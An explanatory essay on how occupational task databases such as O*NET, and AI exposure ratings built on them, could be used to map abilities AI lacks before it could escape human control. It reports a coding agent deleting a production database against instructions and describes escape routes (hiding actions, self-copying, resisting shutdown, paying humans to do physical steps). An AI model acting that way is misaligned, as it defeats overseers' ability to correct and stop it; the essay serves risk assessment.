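# Using occupational task databases to map what AI cannot yet do and to warn of loss of control

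## What occupational task databases record and what loss of control means

An occupational task database lists the occupations in an economy and describes each one in short statements of what its workers do. The best known is the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. It is free to download, and its users include jobseekers, career counsellors and employers. Economists and computer scientists also use it to judge, task by task, what artificial intelligence (AI) could do. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, looked closely at 19 studies of how AI affects work, and 16 of them drew on O*NET.

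Occupational task databases were made to describe jobs, but they might also show which abilities AI still lacks before it could escape human control. An AI system that escaped its developers and stayed out of their control would have to do things that people now do as jobs, such as running servers, getting money, persuading strangers and maintaining machinery. If researchers knew which of these tasks AI still fails at, they would have some idea of how far it is from being able to escape. Whether the databases can be used this way depends a good deal on what they record, and on the meaning of two phrases that people use loosely, "AI can do this task" and "loss of control".

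### How O*NET is built

O*NET recognises 1,016 occupational titles and holds detailed data on 923 of them. Under each occupation sit its task statements, each a single sentence describing a piece of work. O*NET's *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 of them in the current release, or about twenty per occupation. (Looser figures of 19,000 or 20,000 also circulate.)

Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation. This makes occupations hard to compare, because two groups of workers may do nearly the same thing under differently worded statements. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) reports that critics had made this complaint about an older government catalogue, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose job descriptions shared no common language. O*NET addresses the problem with more than 2,000 detailed work activities (DWAs), phrased generally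 enough for several occupations to share. Its *Tasks to DWAs* file holds 24,087 links between tasks and these activities, or about 1.3 per task.

O*NET groups the detailed activities into 325 intermediate activities, and groups those into 41 generalized ones, such as "Working with Computers" or "Handling and Moving Objects". In its *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file, each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity to exactly one generalized activity. The broader levels lose a lot of detail. O*NET defines "Working with Computers" to include both programming and data entry, so a finding that AI can "work with computers" would not show which of the two it can do.

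The database also describes workers' abilities and the conditions they work in. The 52 abilities cover thinking, the senses and the body, and include deductive reasoning, night vision, static strength and finger dexterity. O*NET's *Content Model Reference* groups them in a hierarchy, in which oral comprehension is a verbal ability and verbal abilities are cognitive abilities. The 57 work context elements cover job conditions, such as how often a worker uses the telephone or wears protective equipment, and how serious an uncorrected mistake would be. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), a future release will have 81 of these elements, with additions for remote work, screen exposure and electronic monitoring of staff.

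Workers in each occupation and experts on it rate its tasks, work activities and work context. Occupational analysts update the detailed work activities. The data are updated in batches. The August 2026 release included new data from workers and experts for 208 occupations, while the rest kept their older figures. In December 2025 the program published data on work styles, meaning traits such as dependability, that it had produced with a mixture of AI and expert judgement.

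O*NET's *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and records three ratings of each task, based on survey responses. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance is a mean score from 1 to 5. Frequency records how often people do the task, in bands from yearly or less to hourly or more. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0, and every other rated task is "supplemental". The public website converts importance to a scale of 0 to 100 (subtract 1, divide by 4, multiply by 100), so the cut-off of 3.0 becomes 50. None of the three ratings measures difficulty, so an important and frequent task may still be easy for a person or a machine.

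Medical assistants make a good example because their work is partly clerical and partly physical. The United States had 811,000 of them in 2024, and O*NET lists twenty tasks for the occupation. The table shows one of these tasks, changing a dressing, alongside the closest entries at other levels.

| Level | Number in O*NET | Entry for medical assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | 18,838 | Change dressings on wounds |
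| Detailed work activity | More than 2,000 | Apply bandages, dressings, or splints |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Assisting and Caring for Others |
| Ability | 52 | Finger Dexterity; Arm-Hand Steadiness; Near Vision |
| Work context | 57 | Exposed to disease or infections: 68% answered "Every day" |

The task statement is four words long. It doesn't specify how an assistant recognises an infected wound, how firmly to tape, or what to do when the patient flinches. Other statements for the same occupation combine several jobs in one sentence. Helping the physician includes handing over instruments, giving injections and removing sutures, and "general office duties" range from answering telephones to filling in insurance forms. An AI system might be able to fill in the forms but not remove the sutures. Recording a yes or no for each statement therefore measures what AI can do more coarsely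 than the number of statements suggests, and the lists also leave out some of the work.

The abilities and work context in the table describe medical assistants in general, not the dressing task specifically. The research organisation Epoch AI points out in a review of automation forecasts that O*NET links abilities to its broader work activities. It does not link them to individual tasks, so a researcher who wants to know which of the twenty tasks need steady hands has to infer it from their wording.

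The abilities are also an imperfect guide to AI's limits because they are what a *human* needs to do the job. O*NET's *Information Security Analysts* page gives near vision an importance of 69 out of 100 for the people who defend computer networks, the same score as oral expression and well above finger dexterity, at 35, and memorization, at 31. Analysts need good eyes to read screens and working fingers to type, but a program that receives the same data directly needs neither. A poor robot hand would therefore not keep AI out of this occupation, though it might well keep AI from doing the work of a medical assistant who has to handle a roll of gauze. The importance score for finger dexterity doesn't show whether the job itself requires it or only a human doing the job would need it.

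Other countries organise occupational information differently. The International Labour Organization's International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) mainly sorts jobs into 436 comparable groups, each with a short definition and a few typical tasks. The European Commission's ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations) places about 3,000 occupations under the ISCO groups and describes them by the skills and knowledge they require, whereas O*NET has rated task statements.

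### Four claims about a task

Headlines about AI and work often conflate four claims that each need separate evidence: that AI could help with a task, that AI can complete it, that people use AI for it, and that the task no longer needs a human.

"Exposure" is a rating of how much AI could speed up or do a task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Studies of exposure mostly concern AI helping people. In the best-known version, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), a task is exposed if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, as Putka and colleagues report. The person still does the task. Some measures don't distinguish between helping a person and replacing one. Putka and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kochhar in which raters gave a single answer for how likely AI was to substitute for or complement an activity.

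Completion is stricter than help, because the AI must finish the task to the required standard with no human doing any part of it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces a five-level Human Agency Scale to cover the range between help and completion. It applies the scale to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. At H1 the agent handles the task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input to perform at its best, and at H3 the person and agent do better together than either would alone. At H4 the task fails without human input, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

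A rating of H3 means that a partnership between human and agent gives the best result, not that the agent would fail on its own. An employer who wants the best result has good reason to keep the human, but an AI system acting against its operators' wishes wouldn't need the best result, and adequate work might be enough. Anyone who counts H2 and H3 tasks as things AI "cannot yet do" will therefore probably overestimate how far AI is from dangerous ability. H4 and H5 ratings are better evidence of a real limit, at least while the experts' picture of current systems stays up to date.

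Evidence of use comes from records of what people use AI products for, matched to O*NET's tasks or activities. A match shows that somebody tried AI on a task, but does not by itself show that the answer was good or that the person didn't have to redo much of it. A task's absence from the records is even weaker evidence of what AI can or cannot do, since the task may be missing because an employer forbids AI, because the tool costs too much, or because nobody thought of using it. Putka and colleagues add that the usage studies they reviewed cover chat applications, a narrow part of what AI now does at work.

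Whether humans are still needed depends on much besides AI's ability. Epoch AI criticises most forecasts for focusing on "in-principle-automatability" and neglecting costs, incentives, workflow changes and societal choices. Putka and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which people remain fully responsible for decisions, from automation, in which the system acts without human approval. By that test, a system that does all the work but needs someone to click "approve" has not automated the task. Conversely, tasks sometimes disappear when a firm reorganises its work, so nobody is needed for them even if no machine can do them.

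One of the medical assistant's tasks, recording patients' histories, vital statistics and test results in their medical files, shows how much the answers can differ. AI can help by turning speech into text and putting the text under the right headings. Whether it can complete the task depends on the entry. A laboratory result that arrives electronically can be recorded without a person, but a blood pressure reading has to be taken first, and a history may depend on something the patient only partly said. Some clinics use software that drafts notes from a recording of the visit, while others still type their notes. Even clinics that rely on such drafts will not normally dispense with people, because they will want somebody to check the drafts and take responsibility for mistakes. A researcher who reported only one of these four answers would mislead readers, even if that answer was true.

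For a map of what AI lacks, the most important information is whether AI completes a task, and the reason it doesn't is nearly as important. Humans may still be needed for a task because AI fails at it or because nobody has applied AI to it. A licensing rule that reserves a task for a qualified person protects the patient and the profession, but it would not slow down a system that was already ignoring rules.

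Putka and colleagues also warn that performance in a job may be more than the sum of its parts, because tasks depend on one another and because workers do useful things that no task list covers, such as keeping an organisation running smoothly. The same problem applies to loss of control, because a system might manage every step of an escape in separate trials and still fail to carry out the steps in sequence. It might also need far fewer abilities to escape than any whole occupation demands.

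### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions share this core but differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts, reserves the term for systems "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

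Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook on loss of control from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference between the two definitions with a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. Under the European wording, this arguably means that loss of control has already happened, because the users could not reliably direct the system. The expert panel's wording excludes the incident because the users regained control without much trouble, and no system on the market in 2025 had come near loss of control in that sense.

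Stix and colleagues propose to speak of degrees instead, placed along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set going. This yields three degrees:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here.
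- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. The authors' example is human extinction.

To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and identified 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which is the highest economic threshold that US security agencies used in 2011 to define a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. They score a loss of *d* dollars on a logarithmic scale as 100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts $550 trillion at 100 and the $1.4 billion line at 62. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none counts as a deviation,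 and four end in human extinction.

The three terms are useful, but the measurements behind them are shaky, as the authors partly concede. They could not price persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes of their graph. A brief catastrophe and a long-lasting one of equal cost would therefore land on the same spot. This is unfortunate because a map of missing abilities ought to help most with persistence. A system that can do damage for an afternoon needs far fewer abilities than one that can hold out against people trying to switch it off, and an AI that meant to outlast its human caretakers would also need a great deal of physical work done. The definition of the strict degree also makes it hard to classify a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any say.

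That future could come about in two ways. In active loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to constrain it, for example by hiding what it does, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. In gradual over-reliance, which requires no deception by an AI system, people hand over work and decisions piece by piece, each time for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take them back. The staff who knew how to do the work may have retired, or stopping may have become too disruptive. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because its outcomes are too uncertain for their method.

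The two routes to loss of control require different evidence about the same list of tasks. For active loss of control, the most relevant evidence is which tasks AI can complete, including those nobody has asked it to do. For over-reliance, it is which tasks people actually use AI for, and whether anyone could still do them without it. For example, a firm that has dismissed its payroll clerks may be unable to remove an AI payroll system, even if the system is unimpressive and fails one month in fifty.

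### Dangerous capabilities and capability thresholds

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable catastrophic harm or loss of control. Standard examples are the ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software and the ability of an AI system to copy itself to a computer its developer does not control. Researchers have compiled longer lists of the abilities that matter for escape.

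A task statement describes a piece of work in one occupation, while a capability may be used in dozens of occupations or in none. In O*NET, information security analysts "perform risk assessments" and test a system's security measures. This is ordinary, useful work, rated as a core task with an importance of 78, but much of the knowledge it requires would also help an attacker. A capability is therefore called dangerous because of what it makes possible, and an AI system does not misbehave simply by doing the analyst's job well.

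A system that is able to cause a loss of control will not necessarily do so. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its circumstances. The circumstances are the setting it is deployed in, the resources and openings it has for affecting the world (its "affordances") and the actions it has authority to take (its "permissions"). They base their practical advice on circumstances because, they argue, nobody yet understands well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. In their account, society enters a "state of vulnerability" when advanced systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. From then on, a system with the wrong aims or a malfunction would be enough to trigger one.

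The risk of losing control of an AI system depends on its permissions as well as its abilities, which seriously limits what any map of abilities can show. A moderately able system that controls a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant one with no outside access. But permissions can change in an afternoon, while abilities usually take longer to build, so knowing what AI cannot do even with every permission still gives some warning. That is a reason to make the map, but not to rely on it alone.

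A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has committed to new safeguards, such as tighter security around a model or a halt to its release. Developers have published several thresholds, in different terms. Fixing the level beforehand matters because the pressure to explain away a worrying result is strongest once a valuable product is ready to sell. To show that a system is approaching a threshold, a researcher has to test the specified ability at the specified level. A count of automated tasks doesn't do this unless someone has first worked out which tasks require that ability.

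## How complete and accurate the task lists are

A count of automated tasks can only be as reliable as the task list it uses. An occupation's list can omit tasks its workers do or include tasks that hardly any of them do. Researchers have looked for both errors by asking workers about their jobs.

The lists rest on the sound assumption that people in the same occupation do broadly similar things. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compared 3,606 workers from one generation with 3,656 from a younger one and found that, in both groups, a worker's tasks depended mainly on occupation. But the working paper *Work from Home*, which sorts task descriptions from another of the bureau's surveys into O*NET's activities, finds meaningful variation between jobs within a single occupation. A list of twenty tasks therefore describes a kind of average worker. Any particular nurse or programmer will skip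 some tasks on the list and do others that aren't on it.

Surveys that start from O*NET's own list are better at finding unnecessary entries than missing ones. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes a national survey that asked nearly 14,000 workers which of O*NET's ten most important tasks for their occupation they do. Such a survey can show that nobody does a listed task, but to find tasks missing from the list, researchers have to let workers describe their jobs in their own words.

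### What interviews with workers found

In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) did this for six occupations. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, explains that an interview system collected workers' descriptions of their everyday work, standardised them, and combined them into one list per occupation. The 132 interviewees gave 2,726 task reports, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026), analysts at the O*NET Center accepted these statements, and 318 other workers supplied 7,923 ratings of the tasks' relevance and importance.

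The researchers then compared their lists with O*NET's, using job postings and task reports from workers who had not helped build TaskNet.

| | O*NET 31.0 | TaskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements for the six occupations | 118 | 202 |
| Share of other workers' reported tasks covered | 79% | 89% |
| Share of activities in job postings covered | 70.2% | 72.5% |

Of TaskNet's 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and another 58 refined an existing description. TaskNet matched 75% of O*NET's 118 tasks, which leaves about 30 that did not come up in the interviews. Some of these may be obsolete. Others may be too uncommon to have come up, since 132 interviews across six occupations average only about 22 per occupation. If one worker in twenty does a task, a group of 22 has roughly a one in three chance of including nobody who does it.

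TaskNet's lists are 71% longer than O*NET's, yet they cover only ten percentage points more of what other workers reported. Most of the added statements are therefore probably either things that few workers do or finer descriptions of work that O*NET already covered in broad terms. The gain on job postings is smaller still, at 2.3 points, and each list on its own misses more than a quarter of the advertised activities. (Job postings are themselves an imperfect standard, since employers often advertise for duties that the person they hire will rarely perform.)

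The approval of O*NET's analysts was not a fully independent check, because Phil Lewis of the National Center for O*NET Development co-wrote TaskNet. Their approval also doesn't mean that O*NET has added the 202 statements to its public database, as Nordqvist points out, or that other occupations have a gap of the same size. Interviews can only capture what people can put into words, so they miss a good deal of unwritten know-how.

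Some of the changes reflect AI itself. EconoTimes cites a post in which Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI projects, attributes five new or reshaped tasks to the adoption of AI. The examples are designing prompts and evaluating AI systems, in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Mercor has its own interest in the subject. In a job advertisement titled *Lawyer*, it offered lawyers $73 an hour to help it build a "more accurate version of O*NET".

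Using the new lists raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others, so O*NET's gaps do not consistently make jobs look safer from AI or more at risk than they are. An occupation's exposure is usually an average over its tasks, so adding a task lowers the average if AI couldn't help with that task and usually raises it if AI could.

Missing tasks could have a large effect on an occupation's exposure score. Suppose an occupation has 20 listed tasks, of which 10 are exposed, and interviews reveal 13 more, about TaskNet's average number of new tasks per occupation. With equal weights, exposure would fall from 50% to 30% if none of the new tasks were exposed, and rise to 70% if all of them were. Real additions will usually include both exposed and unexposed tasks, so the effect will be smaller, but the example shows how much an occupation's percentage can depend on which tasks the list's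 writers included.

### How much each task should count

Even a complete task list would not show how much of a job each task takes up. O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes, so researchers estimating what share of an occupation AI can do have to choose how to weight the tasks.

The simplest way to weight tasks is to count them all equally. Eloundou and colleagues did this in their study of exposure, and also tried giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Another option is to weight tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, as *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) does when it compares O*NET's tasks with instructions that people share online for AI agents. The paper leaves out 846 of 18,797 tasks because they lack a valid rating. Even with these weights, no core task can count for more than 1.7 times as much as another, because the scale ends at 5 and a core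 task must score at least 3.0.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, try to get closer to working time by using frequency. They convert each of O*NET's seven frequency bands into a number of occurrences per year:

- yearly or less: 1
- more than yearly: 4
- more than monthly: 24
- more than weekly: 104
- daily: 260
- several times daily: 780
- hourly or more: 2,080

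Workers who say a task isn't part of their job count as doing it zero times. If *R* is the share of workers who do the task, *F*ᵣ the share of those who choose band *r*, and *w*ᵣ the yearly count for that band, the expected number of occurrences per worker is *μ* = *R* × Σ *w*ᵣ*F*ᵣ. For example, if 80% of workers do a task, and half of them do it daily and half several times daily, then *μ* = 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 780) = 416 times a year. The task's share of labour input is its *μ* divided by the sum of *μ* for all tasks in the occupation.

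On this measure, the top three tasks account for about 31% of an average occupation's labour input. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so with equal weights any three would account for only 16%. Work is therefore much more concentrated than it looks from the lists, and an AI system that could do only the top three tasks would take over much more of a job than one would expect from counting tasks.

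The method's weakness is that it treats every occurrence of every task in an occupation as equally long. A one-minute task that someone does every hour gets eight times the weight of a task that fills every afternoon. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that they may give too little weight to rare but lengthy "deep work", but argue that frequency is still the main signal because it varies by three orders of magnitude. However, durations also vary greatly, from perhaps a minute to sign a form to perhaps a whole day to inspect a building. The frequency data also have gaps, since only 12,495 of O*NET's roughly 18,000 tasks had enough responses for the analysis.

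An example with invented figures shows how much the choice matters. A clinic assistant has only four tasks, and AI can complete two of them without human help.

| Task | Times a year | Minutes each time | Hours a year | Can AI complete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File electronic test results | 2,080 | 3 | 104 | Yes |
| Order supplies | 24 | 60 | 24 | Yes |
| Change dressings | 260 | 30 | 130 | No |
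| Prepare patients for examination | 780 | 10 | 130 | No |

With equal weights, AI has automated two of the four tasks, or 50% of the job. Weighting by frequency gives 2,104 of 3,144 occurrences, or 67%, and weighting by time gives 128 of 388 hours, or 33%. The highest figure is twice the lowest, although the AI system has the same abilities in all three calculations. Here the frequency weights are further from the time weights than equal weights are, because the most frequent task is also the quickest.

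The choice of weights also changes estimates from real data. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that tasks exposed to software built on language models account for about 42% of US employment but 52% of the wage bill, because better-paid workers do more of them. Both figures are reasonable for economic questions, and either could lead to a headline about "half of all work", but neither measures how many tasks AI can complete by itself.

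### How the lists age

O*NET has published the date of the last update, the number of workers who supplied information, and the source of the data for its task statements, so researchers can check how old an entry is. Many entries will be several years old. If every year brought a batch as large as August 2026's 208 occupations, updating all 923 would take between four and five years. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, note that O*NET updates its data infrequently and relies on small survey samples. They use a large collection of job postings to produce more current figures. Postings are more current, but they record what employers ask for, which may not be what workers do.

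Work that involves AI can change a lot in a few years. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that some of these tasks become a regular part of their AI use. The company suggests that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, and regularly using a chatbot for a task doesn't make the task part of someone's job. But if the pattern is real, a marketing manager who now writes small programs every week is doing work that O*NET lists only under other occupations.

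New occupations enter the database more slowly than new tasks. O*NET's list of occupations is based on the 2018 edition of the government's Standard Occupational Classification, and the previous edition dates from 2010. People whose line of work emerges between editions will usually appear under an older title until the next one, if they appear at all. Moving between editions requires a crosswalk, a table that links entries in one classification to entries in another. Researchers also often lose detail when they combine O*NET with other data. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, starts with 911 detailed occupations. Averaging those that share a broader code reduces them to 786, and gaps in the other data reduce the main sample to 754.

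The 1977 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles divided work more finely than O*NET does. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) extracts 114,873 task descriptions for 12,374 occupations from that edition. The 2018 version of O*NET yields 20,024 descriptions for 974 occupations. O*NET has more tasks per occupation (about 21, against 9), but it has merged thousands of specialised jobs into broader ones. The wording of the two catalogues differs too much for an exact comparison, but someone who wants to know whether a machine can do a particular specialist's job might find a closer match in the 1977 edition. O*NET's entries for AI researchers are also coarse, and *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of their work.

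The O*NET program may eventually publish its own measures of AI's impact. In their June 2026 review for the program, Putka and colleagues propose sixteen indices. Four cover what determines how well people perform, such as their skills and abilities. Another four cover how people perform their tasks, four cover "contextual performance" (psychologists' term for helpful conduct outside a worker's formal duties), and four cover job performance as a whole.

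Putka and colleagues also want the program to depend as little as possible on data from outside government, because outside organisations may not keep it up to date. This is a reason not to build an official index on an AI company's usage records. They also discuss the limits of expert judgement and set out plans for updating the ratings and testing their reliability. The indices for contextual performance could be especially useful, as they might capture some of the work that task lists omit. The task indices, however, would still miss any task that O*NET doesn't list, even if the ratings of the listed tasks improved.

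### Why a missing task matters more for safety

A missing task is usually a minor problem for an economist estimating how much of a country's work AI could do. If the task takes up 2% of an occupation's working time, omitting it changes that occupation's estimate by at most about two percentage points. Some of these errors will cancel out across hundreds of occupations, because some missing tasks are easy for AI and others are hard.

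Errors don't cancel in this way when the question is whether an AI system could escape human control, because a plan with ten necessary steps fails if any one of them fails. As a rough illustration, suppose that each step is as likely to be on a list as the tasks that TaskNet's second group of workers reported, and that these chances are independent. With O*NET's coverage of 79%, the chance that all ten steps are listed would be only 9%. With TaskNet's 89%, it would be 31%. The true figures could be quite different, because the steps of an escape are not a random sample of work in six occupations. But a list that is good enough for averages may still be missing an essential step from almost every long plan.

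A gap in a task list can make an AI system look more or less capable than it is. If the list omits a step that AI cannot do, researchers may conclude that a system has every ability it needs when it doesn't. This false alarm would waste effort, but it might prompt someone to look more closely. Omitting an easier way to reach the same end would be worse. Suppose a list includes replacing a failed disk in a server, which a system without a body cannot do, but omits hiring a stranger over the internet to replace it. The map would show the disk replacement as a barrier, even though the system could get around it by paying someone.

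Weighting tasks by time improves economic analysis but can make this problem worse. A business may open a company bank account only once, and its staff may restore a computer system from backups once a year. In Bouquet and Sheffi's scheme, a yearly task counts for 1/2,080 as much as an hourly one, yet an AI system trying to survive without its developer might need to do both. Small surveys are also most likely to miss rare tasks. For a safety map, it would therefore be better to keep supplemental and unrated tasks in the list, and to report which necessary tasks AI fails at instead of a weighted percentage.

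## Ratings of which tasks AI could do

To estimate which tasks AI could do, researchers most often ask people or language models to read each task statement and judge whether AI could help, without testing it on the task. Testing an AI system on every task would show which ones it fails at, but O*NET has about 18,800 task statements, so this would be slow and expensive. Ratings are cheap enough to cover the whole economy, and governments and international organisations use them to predict which jobs AI will change.

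### How the best-known ratings work

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the rubric, or set of rating instructions, that many later studies copy or adapt. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their raters had to imagine a worker of average skill who had a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model of the time. The model could take in about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing of the past year's events unless the worker supplied them. Raters judged whether it would cut the time needed for a task by at least half without lowering the quality of the result, and gave the task one of four labels:

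- E0: The model would not halve the time, or would make the result worse. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- E1: The model would halve the time through an ordinary chat interface.
- E2: The model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could, for example by searching a company's records.
- E3: The model would halve the time if it came with a system for viewing and creating images.

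The authors concede that the 50% cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but in their trial ratings it closely matched whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

A task scores 0 for E0, 1 for E1, and 0.5 for E2 or E3. The half score allows for the extra investment that the missing software would need. An occupation's exposure is the weighted mean of its task scores:

*β* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

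Here *s*ᵢ is the score of task *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight (2 for a core task, 1 for a supplemental one). Eloundou and colleagues also calculate a lower figure, in which E2 and E3 count for nothing, and an upper figure, in which they count fully.

Three of the rubric's five labelled examples are task statements, and the other two are broader work activities. The examples come from different kinds of work, so their average doesn't describe a real job, but a real job's average is calculated the same way.

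| Statement (some shortened) | Label | Score | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust, clean, or repair products or processing equipment | E0 | 0 | More than half the task needs hands |
| Apply theoretical expertise to create or apply new technology | E1 | 1 | The model can learn the theory in training |
| Schedule dining reservations | E2 | 0.5 | Booking services exist, and a model could be linked to one |
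| Negotiate purchases or contracts | E2 | 0.5 | A model could help settle disputes if both sides agreed to use it |
| Prescribe medication such as antihistamines | E2 | 0.5 | The model can draft, but a human must decide |

With equal weights, *β* is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The lower figure is 0.2 and the upper figure is 0.8. If the repair task were core and the other four supplemental, *β* would fall to 2.5 / 6, or about 0.42.

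Prescribing medication counts as exposed although, according to the explanation for its label, a person still makes the final decision. Even a score of 1 means only that the worker would finish the task in half the time.

People rated the work activities and some of the tasks, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated all the tasks. Both gave E1 to about 15% of tasks. When E2 and E3 tasks were also counted in full, the share rose to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. These results describe the technology of 2023, but *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that policy studies were still building on them three years later, including studies of Denmark and the United Kingdom that had to match American occupations to those countries' own.

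The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a label should be E1 for 81% of items, but both used E1 so rarely that they would have agreed on about 75% by assigning it at random at the same rates (0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86). The correlation between their E1 labels was only 0.22, compared with 0.59 for the scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The human raters also had little experience of most of the occupations, and when they rated a work activity they usually didn't know which occupations it belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise against treating either set of ratings as the truth.

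### What changes when another model does the rating

Most researchers who want newer scores now have a language model apply the rubric. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested whether the choice of model matters by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same tasks and rubric. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and agreement on the labels fell as low as 57%.

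AI models' ratings differ enough to change what a reader would conclude about particular jobs. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower.

When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment in US counties, the result also varied by model, from a statistically significant fall to an insignificant rise. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin still calls the scores useful indicators of where AI is advancing, but wants researchers to publish the range of plausible estimates instead of one number.

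Yin and her co-authors call the method circular because it uses AI to measure what AI can do. This worry is fair, since a model may misjudge its own abilities or know little about newer systems. But circularity alone would not make three models disagree, because they could all share the same misconceptions. The wording of the tasks probably contributes to the disagreement. Lund and colleagues report that the models in Yin's study disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work, and gave stable results for purely physical or purely linguistic work. They suggest that the disputed jobs depend more on judgement, relationships and tacit knowledge. A simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that a statement such as the medical assistant's "general office duties" covers several activities, and the rubric doesn't specify which one should decide the label.

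### A rating on which models agree

Ratings by language models don't always vary so much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) measured exposure differently, by how feasible it would be to train AI on a task with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and receives a reward for good results. This method has driven much of AI's recent progress, so the ratings might indicate which tasks AI will learn next.

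The rating model first decides whether a task needs a body. If it does, the task scores zero. This happened to 44% of tasks. The model then gives every remaining task a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight questions:

- Can someone check whether the result is right?
- Can developers simulate the setting cheaply?
- Is the necessary information visible to the system?
- How much do cases vary?
- How long is the chain of decisions?
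- How quick and detailed is the feedback?
- Can software operate the tools?
- Does the task leave a product that someone can grade?

If *S* is the mean of the eight scores, the task's index is (*S* − 1) / 9 × 100, so a mean of 7 gives about 67. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' indexes, weighted by each task's importance. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero.

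| | Yin and colleagues | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would AI halve the time? | Could developers train AI on the task? |
| Form of answer | One label | Physical yes or no, then eight scores |
| Rating models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 |
| Agreement on tasks | 57% to 73% identical labels | Correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 |
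| Mean score | 0.14 to 0.51 | 29 to 33 out of 100 |

Several differences could explain the better agreement. A single label must fall on one side of the 50% cut-off, so for tasks near it, a small difference in judgment can move the score by half a point or more. Averaging eight scores reduces the effect of such differences. Questions about whether a result can be checked may also be easier to answer than questions about software nobody has built. The second study also used newer models, which may give more similar ratings. Since both the rubric and the models changed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

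The two measures of agreement also differ, because two models can correlate perfectly even if one always gives higher scores, while identical labels require them to agree on the level. Agreement about physical tasks also raises the correlation. If two models agreed perfectly on which 44% of tasks need a body, but gave the others random scores averaging 50, with a standard deviation of 15, their scores would still correlate at about 0.83. The real models matched on 94% to 95% of the physical decisions and correlated above 0.83, so they must agree to some extent about desk work too, but less than a figure of 0.9 suggests. The closeness of the three means is better evidence that the method is stable.

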